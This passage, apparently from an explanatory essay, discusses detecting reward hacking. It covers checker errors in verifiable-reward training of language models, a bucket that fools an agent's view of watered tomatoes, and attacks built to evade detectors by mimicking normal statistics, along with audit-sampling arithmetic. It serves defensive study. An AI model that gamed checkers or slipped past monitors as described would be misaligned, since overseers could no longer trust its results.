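Such a check needs information that the score doesn't contain. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for language models that learn from an automatic checker, such as one that runs a program against a set of tests. Some wrong answers pass the checker. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every accepted answer right in one and some accepted answers wrong in the other. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so the answers, probabilities and gradients follow the same distribution in both worlds. Any monitor that uses only these data therefore raises an alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-positive rate.

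The proof allows any accepted answer to be right or wrong. Language-model judges do better than guessing because they understand programming and can rule out many of these possibilities, but that knowledge comes from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues add audits, which determine whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In their experiments, using the audits to correct training led to fewer accepted errors and more correct answers.

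The measure of results has to track the intended goal, because reward hacking raises the training reward. It should also not depend on the agent's inputs. One of Opryshko and colleagues' grid worlds contains a bucket that makes every tomato look watered to the agent, and their method worked there only when it used a model of the true state. An independent measure matters even more because, as *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows, an opponent who knows the detector can limit how far its effects depart from normal statistics.

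Results can be slower than likelihood scores to reveal a problem. If the goalkeeping robot's save rate falls from 81% to 64%, the drop takes about 50 shots to reach three standard errors, while a single wild command can trigger a likelihood alarm at once. A lower save rate also doesn't identify the cause. To narrow it down, the tester can put the keeper back in front of its old kickers. If it recovers, the new opponents or conditions are responsible, and if it doesn't, the fault is probably in the keeper. Recovery still doesn't show whether the new opponents manipulated the keeper or just played better. Hiding the opponent from the agent can help distinguish the two, as it did for the runner that won far more often when it couldn't observe the adversary.

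A score can also make audits more efficient. If 5% of cases are failures, 60 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the score flags a tenth of all cases, and those include half the failures, a quarter of the flagged cases are failures. Auditing 11 of them then gives roughly the same chance. The tester still needs some random audits, because the other half of the failures look normal.
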